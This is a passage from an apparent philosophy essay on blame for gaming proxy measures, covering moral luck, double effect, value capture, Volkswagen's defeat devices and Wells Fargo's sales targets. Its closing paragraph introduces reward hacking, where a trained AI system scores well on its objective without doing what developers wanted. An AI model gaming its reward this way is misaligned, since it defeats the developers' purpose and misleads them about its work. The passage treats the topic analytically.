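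Other generals may never have doubted the count. Sher and Clarke would ask whether they could and should have doubted it. An experienced officer knows that subordinates shade their reports when their jobs are at stake, and he could have sent someone to look at a battlefield. An official in Washington who saw only the totals had less evidence, though he could have asked how units arrived at them. FitzPatrick would ask why a general never doubted the count, and would blame him if the reason was that high numbers suited him.

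The enemy's tolerance for losses was much harder to judge, because it depended on what the leaders in Hanoi would put up with. Underestimating it could have been an honest mistake early in the war, but was harder to excuse after years of high counts and no collapse. Kinnard's generals disagreed about the strategy too. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent called search-and-destroy operations sound, 26 per cent thought they had been sound only at first, and 32 per cent called them unsound. Nearly twice as many generals called the count inflated as called the operations unsound. Those who believed in attrition but distrusted the count had a particular reason to insist on honest figures, since they couldn't otherwise tell whether the strategy was working.

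### Two managers and the weather

Suppose two helpline managers in different regions pay the same bonuses, have the same suspicion that some callers are going without heating, and decide not to check. The first has a mild winter, few boilers break down, and nobody is harmed. The second has weeks of hard frost, and three of her customers end up in hospital. Philosophers call it moral luck when something outside a person's control seems to affect how much blame she deserves.

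The case for blaming them equally is that they took the same gamble with the same knowledge, and neither controls the weather. Guerrero thinks that people who run a needless moral risk are to blame even if nothing of value turns out to have been at stake. He argues that we blame a driver who goes through a stop light without knowing the way is clear, even when we know the junction was deserted. He also suggests that a virtue ethicist would consider a reckless driver who hits somebody no worse than an equally reckless one who doesn't.

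On the other side, the second manager has put three people in hospital, while the first has hurt nobody. The second manager's customers resent being left in the cold, not her attitude to risk, and they can demand an apology and compensation from her that nobody can demand from the first manager. A defender of equal blame can accept all this by distinguishing how much a person has to answer for from how badly she behaved. That accounts for the compensation, but a customer in hospital may still not accept that the second manager is no more to blame than the first.

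Another argument against equal blame is that luck is hard to remove from blame entirely. It was partly luck that either woman was running a helpline and that she had an incurious temperament. Sher's view accepts much of this. If the dispute at the school had not happened, Alessandra would presumably have come straight back to the van, and nobody would have blamed her. But luck affected what Alessandra did, by creating the situation in which she forgot, whereas with the managers it affected only what happened afterwards. It is consistent to let the first kind of luck affect blame and not the second.

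Bad results may also distort our judgement. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that when people see harm, they assume the person responsible didn't care, and blame her for that. Samuel Murray and colleagues found evidence against this in 2019. When people judged someone who had forgotten something, they considered mainly whether she had an adequate opportunity to remember, and gave less weight to how much she seemed to care. But an outcome can also affect what we think a person could have noticed. When we hear about the three customers in hospital, we may assume that the second manager had more warning than the first.

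In real cases, it is often sensible to guess that the manager whose measure did more harm had more warning, because a measure that does great harm has usually shown some signs of it. Here the guess would be wrong, because the example stipulates that the two managers had the same warning. Without that guess, the case for blaming the second manager more for her decision looks weak, however much more she owes her customers.

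By spring, though, the managers know different things. The second has seen the harm her bonuses can do, and if she renews them, her decision will be much harder to defend. The first has learned almost nothing from a mild winter, but may well take it as proof that the bonuses are safe. If her company reviews its bonuses only after somebody gets hurt, she will still be paying them when the next hard frost comes.

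## The view that blame depends on the optimiser's aims and concerns

The two helpline managers took the same gamble with the same warning, so a theory that bases blame only on what people knew treats their decisions alike. Many optimisers defend themselves on other grounds. A head teacher who says "we only meant to raise the score" may admit that she foresaw the harm but deny that she aimed at it. Another may say that she hated losing the science lessons. Both teachers assume that blame depends on a person's aims or concerns as well as on what she knew.

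### One act under several descriptions

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person didn't know they were doing the thing. Since any act has many true descriptions, a person may know about it under one and not under another. In an extract in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is one of Smith's planks. This single act is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing one of Smith's planks".

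The head teacher's change to the timetable can also be described in several ways. If we ask why she is dropping science, she says it is to make room for reading. She wants more reading to raise the score, and a higher score to keep her job. Each answer adds a description under which she is acting intentionally. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that these answers reverse the order in which a person reasons from her end to the means. She started with the aim of keeping her job and reasoned from there to dropping science, so she can't say that dropping it was no part of her plan.

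It is less clear that she intends her pupils to be ignorant of science. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping drinking water into a house and knows that someone has poisoned the supply. If he says he is poisoning the people inside so that better rulers will replace them, he is poisoning them intentionally. But he might say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his "job of pumping". Anscombe holds that this kind of answer does not mark the poisoning as intentional, although she also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say. A head who said she was only doing the timetable would be giving the same kind of answer. Even if it were true, it would not excuse much, since few people would call the man at the pump innocent.

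### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

The doctrine of double effect gives some support to people who foresee a harm without intending it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would not permit causing the same harm as a means to that good. The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Many people think only the second pilot acts permissibly.

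Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect set four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be her means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to make up for the harm. Many writers add that she must try to reduce the harm. Michael Walzer argues that she must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to do so.

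Anscombe thought the doctrine of double effect essential but widely abused. In *War and Murder* (1961), she accepts that someone who goes to prison rather than do something does not intend to lose his job, though he knows he will. But she accuses her fellow Catholics of "double-think about double effect" over the killing of innocent people in war. In a passage reprinted in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect*, she calls it "nonsense to pretend" that people do not intend the means they choose.

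To tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect, we can ask whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. If every caller's boiler started working by itself a minute after the call, the helpline manager's advisers would still finish just as many calls an hour, so the cold flats are a side effect of her plan. But an adviser who gives useless advice on a quiet afternoon, hoping that people will ring again, needs their boilers to stay broken. The rat farmers of Hanoi also needed the harm, since they could not sell tails without breeding the animals that the officials wanted to get rid of.

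The head teacher is somewhere in between. Her pupils' ignorance doesn't raise the score, which would be just as high if their parents taught them the missing science at home. But she has to take the hours for the reading lessons from somewhere, so the loss of science lessons is a means to the higher score. If school is the only place where these children would learn any science, it seems artificial to say that she intends to take away the lessons but not the learning. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution to it.

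Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine partly avoids the problem. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve her purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. The harm need not be useful to her. By this standard, the head teacher has a weaker defence than she thought, because she moves the children into extra reading lessons for the sake of marks that will help her, and they miss science as a result. Quinn thinks such acts need a larger benefit to justify them than acts that cause harm indirectly, but he doesn't conclude that they are always wrong.

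The same policy can also change from one kind of case to the other. In the two-subject school that starts at (3, 3), taking from science becomes the means of raising the score only when the spare capacity runs out. Someone might truthfully say in the first year that science is not part of her plan, but the same statement may be false in the third, even though she is still just "raising reading".

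But taking something as a means is not always wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a head teacher who moves an hour from science because half the class can't read is also using the science hour as a means. She therefore can't describe the loss as a mere side effect of teaching reading. She has to defend taking the hour, and how much the children benefit matters more to that defence than how much the score rises.

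Optimisers may have no defence even when the harm they cause is a side effect. The manager does not intend to leave hundreds of elderly people without heating, but that harm is out of proportion to the benefit of answering the phone faster, and she has not tried anything less harmful, such as paying only for calls that solve the problem. Anscombe makes a similar point about war in her pamphlet against an honorary degree for President Truman. She allows that bombing munitions factories as carefully as possible is not murder, even though it will certainly kill some innocent people, but adds that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder".

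### The chairman who didn't care

Most people seem unwilling to excuse someone for a harm that he foresaw and didn't mind. *Gamification, Side Effects, and Praise and Blame for Outcomes* (Nyholm, 2024) describes two stories that the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. In one, an adviser tells a company's chairman that a new policy will make a lot of money but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make money. The company adopts the policy, and both predictions come true. Most people who read this say that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other story, the policy will help the environment. The chairman gives the same reply, but people tend to say that he did not help it intentionally.

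According to Nyholm, nobody disputes that people answer this way, but philosophers disagree about why. Knobe first concluded that the concept of intentional action has a moral element, so people more readily call an effect intentional when they judge it to be bad. Nyholm thinks it more plausible that praise and blame have different requirements. A person normally has to be trying to bring about a good result to deserve clear praise for it, but can deserve blame for a bad result just by letting it happen as a side effect of pursuing something else.

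If Knobe is right, people may call a harm a side effect because they already think it permissible. This is a difficulty for double effect, since the harm's being a side effect then can't be what makes it permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Readers may say that he intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverts the trolley from five people onto one merely foresaw a death. People who argue about measures may do something similar. Supporters of a reading drive will tend to call the lost science a side effect, and opponents of league tables to call it deliberate. It is safer to ask whether the score could have risen without the loss.

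Nyholm applies these ideas to gamification, which means adding points, badges or rankings to an activity so that people do more of it. His running app ranks him against his wife and father-in-law, so he runs more. As side effects, he becomes healthier and thinks of the app's shoe brand whenever he needs new gear. Similarly, people who compete for "likes" on social media stay online longer, which lets the company sell more advertising.

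Nyholm argues that players who know their game has a bad side effect are to blame for it, though less so than if they had been aiming at it. He holds the designer fully responsible for the players acting in ways that have these effects, even though the players do the harm, because getting them to act that way is the designer's broader aim.

His reply fits companies that want the side effect. It fits most cases of proxy failure less well, because whoever sets the measure usually wants the target to improve. An education authority, for example, gains nothing when children learn less science. It wants head teachers to pursue higher scores, and at worst it foresees the damage. On Nyholm's account, foreseeing the damage may still be enough for blame, but the authority can claim the same reduction in blame as the players, since it was not aiming at the harm either.

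### Blame for caring too little

The chairman makes the same remark in both stories, and it counts against him both times. People blame him for a harm he didn't mind and give him no credit for a benefit he didn't want. One natural explanation is that they are judging how much he cares. Many philosophers think they are right to, following P. F. Strawson's idea that praise and blame respond to the quality of a person's will, roughly their regard for other people's interests.

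Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert use this idea against the volitionists. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ancient slaveholder beats a slave. He may never have wondered whether slavery is wrong, but the beating still shows that he disregards the slave's interests, and on this view that is enough for blame. Talbert writes that even wrongdoers who aren't at fault for their moral ignorance can express the judgement that others' "objections can be overlooked". Harman goes further, holding that a person can be to blame for the false moral belief itself if it shows too little concern.

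Arpaly requires the least awareness of the three. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, although he couldn't say so. Paulina Sliwa disagrees, because she thinks people deserve moral praise only for doing the right thing intentionally, which Huck can't do without knowing that it is right. A head teacher might similarly keep a weekly science lesson that lowers the school's marks, while scolding herself for being too soft to cut it. Arpaly would give her credit if she kept the lesson because the children need it.

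On this view, two head teachers who draw up the same score-raising timetable with the same knowledge can also differ in blame. If only one of them cares about the science, the one who doesn't is more to blame. A volitionist might reach the opposite verdict, as with the helpline manager and her anxious colleague.

But it is easy to feel regret, or to claim to. A head who expresses regret about the science every September and changes nothing may be no more concerned than her colleague. The requirement to reduce foreseen harm is a better test of concern because it depends on what a person would give up. If she lends out science books, runs a lunchtime club and tells the authority what its test is doing, she shows some concern for what the children are losing, though rather little if she would do these things only when they left the score untouched.

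### When the number becomes the goal

A person can also lose sight of the difference between the measure and the target. Our head may have gone into teaching because she wanted children to be curious. After fifteen years of league tables, she chooses staff and plans lessons to raise the school's position, and judges her own career by it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a simplified measure replaces someone's richer values.

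Accounting researchers study a related phenomenon called surrogation, in which managers lose sight of what a measure stands for and act as though the measure were the thing itself. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers more satisfied may come to believe that the survey score is the same thing as their satisfaction. Surrogation and value capture often occur together, but a head teacher whose values have been captured has come to want something different, while one who surrogates may still want her pupils to learn and be mistaken about whether they are learning.

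Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term "surrogation", reported experiments in 2012 in which people made decisions as managers, given both a strategy and a measure of it. The managers tended to act as if the measure were the strategy, even when the choice that maximised the measure worked against the strategy. Paying them by the measure strengthened this tendency. It persisted when the researchers removed the incentives, and when maximising the measure meant giving up pay, so the managers were not simply after the money. The tendency was weaker when pay depended on several measures of the strategy rather than one.

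The three researchers suggest that people substitute an easy question for a hard one without noticing. In a second study, published in 2013, they found that managers surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy. Just taking part in the discussion did not seem to have the same effect.

Later studies complicate the question of blame because they differ on whether surrogation is involuntary. Paul Black and colleagues found in 2021 that showing managers a measure can be enough to produce surrogation, even when no pay depends on it and managers are told that it matters no more than other measures. A related brain-imaging study interpreted surrogation as an involuntary mistake that people can overcome with effort. But Jeremiah Bentley's experiments, published in 2019, suggest that some people talk themselves into it. Paying people based on a single measure led them to distort their decisions,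 which then led them to change their beliefs about how the measure affected the outcome, possibly to match what they had done. When people could explain their decisions in writing, they distorted those decisions less and surrogated less.

Tayler and Michael Harris have used surrogation to explain the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. They think managers let the number of products sold to each customer replace the strategy of building long-term relationships. This may be true of the managers, but it is much harder to believe of an employee who opened an account that the customer had not asked for, because the employee could not easily have mistaken that for building a relationship.

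### Right results for the wrong reasons

Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in a 2026 paper that turning work into a game does moral damage even when it improves results (summarised in Miller, *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*). Kim thinks that workers who chase badges and rankings stop acting for the reasons that make their work worth doing, so their actions "remain right in outcome but become defective in moral quality". He also fears that if metrics replace justifications throughout a workplace, staff will lose the shared language they use to discuss what their profession is for.

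One of Kim's cases is a pharmaceutical help desk run by Omnicare, where an employee said she couldn't wait to see her badges each night. Her enthusiasm shows that the badges motivated her, but not that she had stopped caring about the people she helped. Kim also cites former drone operators who compared their missions to a video game. They may have felt this way because they were killing people through a screen, regardless of the leaderboard.

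Kim's argument is mainly about praise. An adviser who solves a caller's problem only to earn a badge has done nothing blameworthy, and Nyholm would give her some credit if she cares a little about the caller and uses the badge to motivate herself. The danger comes when earning the badge conflicts with the caller's interests. An adviser who still cares about the caller has a reason to notice the conflict and give up the badge, while one who cares only about the badge has no reason to do either.

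### Whether capture excuses

If surrogation has stopped our head from seeing any gap between the score and her pupils' learning, she seems to have made an ordinary mistake of fact, because she wants the children to learn and believes that they are learning. Most philosophers who tie blame to concern would excuse her, since they think people must know roughly what they are doing before an act can show how much they care. Angela Smith is an exception, arguing that failing to notice something can itself reveal a lack of concern, as when someone forgets a friend's birthday. That inference is often right about birthdays, but the experiments make it risky for measures. If seeing a number is enough to make people confuse it with the goal, a head who confuses them may care about her pupils' learning as much as anyone.

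The excuse is weaker if she went through the sequence that Bentley describes. In that case, she started cutting science while she still knew that the score left it out, and came to believe sincerely in the score only later, because she was uncomfortable cutting lessons that she thought mattered. Theories that trace blame back to an earlier moment could blame her for the cuts she made before her belief changed, and for later losses if she had some idea at the time that she might come to trust the score.

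Value capture is harder to treat as a mistake, because the head's concerns have changed. For Arpaly, Harman and Talbert, a head who has stopped caring about her pupils' education has a worse will than one who cuts science with a bad conscience, so capture makes her more blameworthy. A good argument for this view is that, if capture were an excuse, a head could become less blameworthy by continuing to cut science until she no longer minded, while a colleague who still felt guilty about doing so would remain fully to blame.

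Levy and FitzPatrick disagree about Mr Potter, but both would ask what we could reasonably have expected of a captured head, who may no longer have any thought that would lead her back to science. Talbert accepts that such people may be unable to reason their way to the right act, but he does not think it unfair to blame someone who knowingly and deliberately harms us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Talbert's side asks what an act shows about the person, while their opponents ask what we may fairly demand of her and hold against her.

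Both can be partly right about the same head teacher. Parents may conclude that she no longer cares about much of their children's education, and want someone else to run the school, without working out whether she could have resisted fifteen years of pressure from league tables. The claim that she deserves to suffer for it needs more justification.

The letter from the secondary school would help to show which kind of head she is. A head who had been surrogating would be alarmed to hear that her pupils were far behind in science, because she thought she had been teaching them well, and she would lose her excuse if she then changed nothing. A captured head might ask only whether science was going to count in next year's table. That response would show that she lacked a reason to care about her pupils' science more than she lacked information about it, and on Talbert's view she is already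 to blame.

### Whether it matters who did the capturing

Arpaly and Harman give little weight to how people came to have their concerns. If a head doesn't care about her pupils' science, they think it makes little difference whether the league tables wore her down or she never cared. This is hard to accept when someone else set out to change what she cares about. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and mid-level managers and concluded that senior managers deliberately design dashboards, the screens that display a firm's key measures, so that the managers below them will treat the measures as the strategy.

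Suppose a new recruit has worked from such a screen since her first day, while a runner downloads an app because she knows she won't exercise without a score to beat. The runner chose the measure, knew why she was choosing it and could have foreseen that she might start running on an injured knee to protect her ranking. The recruit had no similar opportunity. If both end up caring only about the number, their present concerns may be equally poor, but we could have expected more of the runner. So how each woman came to care only about the number affects at least what she deserves, even if it doesn't change what her present conduct shows about her.

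A recruit can't use her training as an excuse for ever. Once callers start telling her that they have no heating, she has a reason to question the number, however she was trained. An employer who deliberately teaches staff to treat a number as the goal isn't necessarily doing anything sinister, since the managers in a later study thought that well-designed dashboards improved both their own and their firm's performance. But such an employer can hardly expect staff to notice when the number stops reflecting the goal, and so has more reason to watch for this itself.

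## How blame divides between those who set a measure and those who game it

An employer that has taught its staff to treat a number as the goal can hardly put all the blame on them when they chase it, but it isn't to blame for everything they do to raise it. If the helpline manager offers two advisers the same bonus for each finished call, one may earn it by learning more about boilers, while the other hangs up on callers and records their problems as solved.

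An adviser who learns about boilers is working towards the target. She can also shift effort towards what the measure counts, for instance by answering easy questions first and leaving difficult callers on hold. She can use a loophole, which the rules allow but which does nothing for callers, such as splitting one enquiry into two calls. Or she can falsify the record. Falsification is always gaming, and so is using a loophole she knows helps nobody. Shifting effort, like the head teacher's timetable cuts, is harder to classify.

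### Four responses to an emissions test

European carmakers have responded to emissions tests in all four ways. The European Union wants new cars to emit less carbon dioxide on the road. For years its regulators measured emissions with a laboratory test in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and in 2009 they set penalties for makers whose new cars emitted too much on average.

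*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official results with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. It found that emissions on the road exceeded those in the laboratory by 8 per cent in 2001 and 39 per cent in 2017. The table uses only records from a German website where drivers log their fuel, which give a slightly smaller gap.

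| Year | Official test (grams per km) | Estimate for the road (grams per km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30 per cent over this period and road emissions by only about 10 per cent. This is not proxy failure, because the target, road emissions, still improved, but most of the apparent progress appeared only in laboratory tests. T&E's *Mind the Gap 2016* (2016) forecast that the gap between the two figures would reach 50 per cent before 2020. It levelled off at around 40 per cent, perhaps because makers had already met their 2015 limit or had run out of ways to exploit the test.

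Some of the fall in the road figure presumably came from better cars. An engine that burns less fuel in all conditions lowers both the test figure and the road figure, and nobody deserves blame for building one, even if the maker only wanted to avoid a penalty.

Carmakers also shifted effort towards what the test counted. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when a car is standing still, save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Testers leave the air conditioning off, so making it more efficient doesn't improve a car's test result. Drivers still get some benefit from a stop-start system, just as the head teacher's pupils get some benefit from extra reading.

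Tuning a car to the test's known sequence of speeds is closer to a loophole, especially if the changes do nothing on an ordinary journey. Makers also supplied the air and rolling resistance figures used to set the rollers' resistance, and independent testers measured higher values. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap to these figures. Another attributes more than half of it to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. The gap also tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model, as expected if engineers were fitting each new design to the test.

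Volkswagen went further in tests for different pollutants, nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the test and ran the emissions controls fully only while it lasted. American regulators exposed this "defeat device" in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen later failed to overturn an English ruling that it had fitted defeat devices, according to The Car Expert's *High Court rejects Volkswagen appeal over emissions scandal*. The company said that it had not lived up to its own standards, but that its customers had suffered no loss.

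Volkswagen lied by presenting the car tested in the laboratory as a fair sample of the cars people would drive. Nobody had to alter a reading, because the instruments correctly recorded what that car emitted. A head teacher who changes her pupils' answers on a test, by contrast, lies about what they wrote.

### The High Court's definition of a defeat device

Other carmakers deny doing anything like this, and in July 2026 the High Court in London mostly agreed with them. About 1.6 million people had brought claims alleging that some diesel cars controlled nitrogen oxides less effectively on the road than in the test. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside it, according to the official summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026).

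The judge, Sara Cockerill, held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and that its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it senses that feature. The claimants could not succeed just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that she found prohibited devices in only three of the 20 sample cars, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. Under a broader definition, she would have found some in cars from every lead manufacturer, though most of the allegations would still have failed.

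The claimants' lawyers say that courts elsewhere in Europe use a broader definition. In October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026).

Cockerill's definition depends much more on purpose than on harm. She ruled against a device that adjusted the coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars, although Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports her as saying that it did not make the emissions controls less effective. Yet a setting that increased pollution on every cold morning could be lawful if nobody had designed it to do better in the test. This may be a sensible definition of cheating in a test, but the harm to people with asthma depends on what cars emit on the road.

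### Whether gaming within the rules is wrong

A carmaker that used only loopholes might say that the rules defined its task. The regulators asked for a certain result on the test rollers, and it delivered that result. They had lawyers and engineers who could have helped them write a different test. If each maker had to guess what the regulators really wanted, the makers would guess differently, and the most conscientious would lose business to the least. Similarly, a footballer who wastes time near the end of a match to protect a lead makes the match worse to watch, but few people think he wrongs the other side.

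The comparison with football works only if everyone affected has agreed to play. People who live beside a main road never agreed to let the test determine how much nitrogen dioxide they breathe. A carmaker has the same duty as anyone else not to harm them without a good reason, and had that duty before the test existed. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues more generally that society lets firms compete hard for profit because competition usually benefits everyone, so firms should not profit from the cases in which it doesn't, such as pollution that the law fails to prevent.

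Customers also have a complaint, because they rely on the official figures when they choose a car. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap costs an average buyer about 400 euros a year in unexpected fuel. A carmaker misleads its customers if it prints a figure in its brochure knowing that its cars will burn far more fuel on the road. This is true even if the law requires the figure, because the carmaker could add a realistic estimate underneath.

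Honest competitors lose too, because a maker that reports more realistic figures has to spend more on building cleaner cars to meet the same limit. Makers that use loopholes therefore gain from other firms' restraint and make that restraint harder to afford. This pressure partly excuses a maker that reluctantly follows the rest, but not one that looks for new loopholes before others have found them.

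The claim that the rules define the task is stronger in some cases than in others. If an office quiz awards points for speed, a player who presses the buzzer before she knows the answer wrongs nobody. The head teacher can hardly use that defence, because her job was to educate children before the authority wrote its test, and the authority uses the test only as evidence of how well she does it. A carmaker is somewhere between the two. Its job is to sell cars, and cleaner air is the regulators' aim, so it may have no duty to make the air as clean as it can. But it still has a duty not to make the air worse to get a better test result.

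### Search-engine consultants and the grey area

People who game a measure often can't tell exactly where acceptable tactics end. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises Malte Ziewitz's study of consultants in the United Kingdom who are paid to push clients' websites up Google's results. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad techniques, but Ziewitz found that the consultants often use techniques that fall between the two, and have to keep working out what is acceptable. He calls this "ethical work" and thinks people will have to do it under any system that ranks them. He also thinks the phrase "gaming the system" wrongly implies that users are either good or bad.

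He starts with the American retailer J. C. Penney. In 2011 *The New York Times* reported that large numbers of irrelevant pages linked to the company's website, which made Google's algorithm treat the site as more relevant than it was. The company appeared high in Google's search results just before the Christmas shopping season. When Google found out, it pushed the site far down the rankings.

The tactic did nothing for people searching for a dress, so it was gaming if J. C. Penney or its consultants knew about the links. Milder tactics are harder to judge. Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable if buying them isn't, and whether a struggling small business may do what a large retailer may not. A small shop with good products might need some help to appear in the results at all, and its tactics could then even improve the results for searchers.

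Ziewitz's findings count against the claim that the rules define the task. If the rules did, the consultants could look up whether a tactic was acceptable. Instead they have to think about what a search engine is for and whom the tactic would mislead. But their uncertainty is a good reason to blame them less for honest mistakes in the grey area. It doesn't excuse someone who fills the web with links she knows are worthless, because many cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred in places.

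Google wrote and enforced the guidelines for its search engine, and profited from it. A company that ranks other people's websites and leaves the owners to guess at the limits creates much of the work of deciding what is ethical, so it should have some patience with those who guess wrong.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Like the officials in Hanoi, those who set a measure can often foresee that people will game it, even if they can't foresee how. The American bank Wells Fargo also had direct evidence of gaming.

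The bank used the number of products it sold to each household as a proxy for lasting relationships, and its executives promoted a goal of eight. Branch staff who kept missing their sales targets could lose their jobs. Some met the targets by selling accounts the customers needed. Others pushed products on people who had little use for them, or persuaded a customer to open a second account where one would do. Thousands of employees opened accounts without the customer's permission.

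In September 2016 American regulators announced that staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards in this way. The bank later raised its estimate of the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. In the five years before the announcement, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices but kept the sales targets, which it dropped only afterwards.

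The bank's own investigators had warned it much earlier. According to a report the independent directors published in 2017, a 2004 internal memo said that cases of "sales gaming" had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The memo noted that employees felt they could not meet their goals without gaming, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. In the terms used here, anyone who read it had specific knowledge of how the measure was failing and observed knowledge that it already was.

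A manager who dismisses one employee for forging a customer's consent may reasonably think that the employee was dishonest. Each later dismissal is further evidence that the targets are at fault, and after hundreds of them in many different branches, the targets are a much better explanation than individual dishonesty.

The executives at Wells Fargo can be blamed even though the employees were adults who chose to deceive customers. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when a person freely and knowingly does harm, we normally trace the harm to her and not to whoever gave her the opportunity. If a shopkeeper forgets to lock up and a burglar empties the till, we attribute the theft to the burglar. But the executives did more than give employees an opportunity to deceive customers. They pressured them to do it, and an employee who expects to lose her job for missing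 a target is not acting as freely as a burglar. Even when an act is entirely free, someone else may have had a duty to prevent it. We can blame a security guard for leaving a door unlocked and still blame the burglar just as much.

The threat of dismissal excuses some employees more than others. An employee who opened a dormant account in a customer's name after her manager told her to do whatever it took has a fair claim to reduced blame, and a much stronger one than an employee who forged signatures for a bigger bonus. Most of their colleagues seem to have worked under the same targets without forging anything, so honesty was possible, though it may have ended some careers.

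Penalties eventually reached the bank's senior executives. The board took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay awarded to John Stumpf, the chief executive, and about $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. In 2020 Stumpf accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking, and the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Tolstedt accepted a $17 million fine and a ban in 2023, and later received three years' probation for obstructing bank examiners, not for setting or enforcing the targets.

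The branch staff were punished first, because individual forgeries are easy to prove. An executive who sets a target never touches a false account and can truthfully say that she told everyone to obey the rules. Investigators who look only for rule-breakers will therefore usually catch the staff who gamed the measure but not the executive who set it.

European regulators also had plenty of warning about their emissions test, and in 2017 they began to replace it. According to the ICCT, a research group, the new test cut the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions from 33 per cent to 8 per cent for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars registered in Germany in 2018. But *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim* (Russel, 2024) reports that the gap had grown to about 14 per cent by 2022. After two decades of such figures, a regulator could expect carmakers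 to learn to optimise for any fixed test. Regulators can now check the target against data that the EEA, the EU's environment agency, publishes on the fuel new cars actually use.

Those who set a measure may sometimes be to blame for its errors even when no one games it. Official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids depend on an assumption about how much people drive them on electricity. newmobility.news (2026) reports an ICCT study in which these cars emitted on average 99 grams per kilometre more on the road than the official values for 2021 to 2023. If drivers plug in less often than the formula assumes, the figure will be wrong even if every maker is honest. Makers who know this still owe their customers a realistic figure, but only the regulators can change the formula.

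### Why blame doesn't have to add up

The blame that Wells Fargo's executives deserve for the bank's false accounts need not reduce the blame that branch staff deserve. If blame were a fixed amount divided among the thousands of people involved, each would deserve almost none.

Compensation has a fixed total to be divided among those responsible, but blame does not. A customer who lost $100 should get $100 back, however many people contributed to the loss. But suppose two people together push a parked van into a shop window, each knowing exactly what will happen. Each has done something seriously wrong, and would have been no more to blame for doing it alone. A third person pushing would not reduce the blame on either of them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit called it a mistake in moral mathematics to give each person an equal share of what a group does together.

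Other people's involvement reduces someone's blame only by changing her own situation. A manager's threats give an employee less freedom. A lawyer's assurance that a practice is legal may give her a good reason to believe that it is. A junior analyst who sees only one branch's figures can't be expected to notice a national pattern. These are ordinary excuses, and each has to apply to the person who uses it, so she can't excuse herself merely by pointing out that thousands of others took part.

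One maker's cars, tuned to pass an emissions test, may make no measurable difference to anyone's lungs, even though all the makers' cars together do a great deal of harm. If this excused each maker, they could together make a city's air unfit to breathe and nobody would be to blame. It is more plausible that a maker acts wrongly by knowingly adding to such a harm, even if no victim could trace her illness to its cars. It is also a weak excuse that a competitor would have sold the same cars anyway. That may show that restraint would have saved nobody, but people can be to blame for taking part in a harm they could not have prevented alone.

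The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding anyone responsible in a large organisation "the problem of many hands". The problem is partly real, because an organisation can divide its work so finely that no one person knows enough to be at fault. But somebody usually decided how to divide it. An executive who arranges for sales figures to reach her desk every morning and complaints to go to another department has some responsibility for not knowing about the complaints.

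### When a trained system does the gaming

At Wells Fargo, people set the measure and other people gamed it. When developers train an AI system, they set the measure and the system exploits it. Training adjusts the system to raise a score, called the objective or reward function. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when the system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Few people think today's systems can deserve blame, so the question is whether the developers do.

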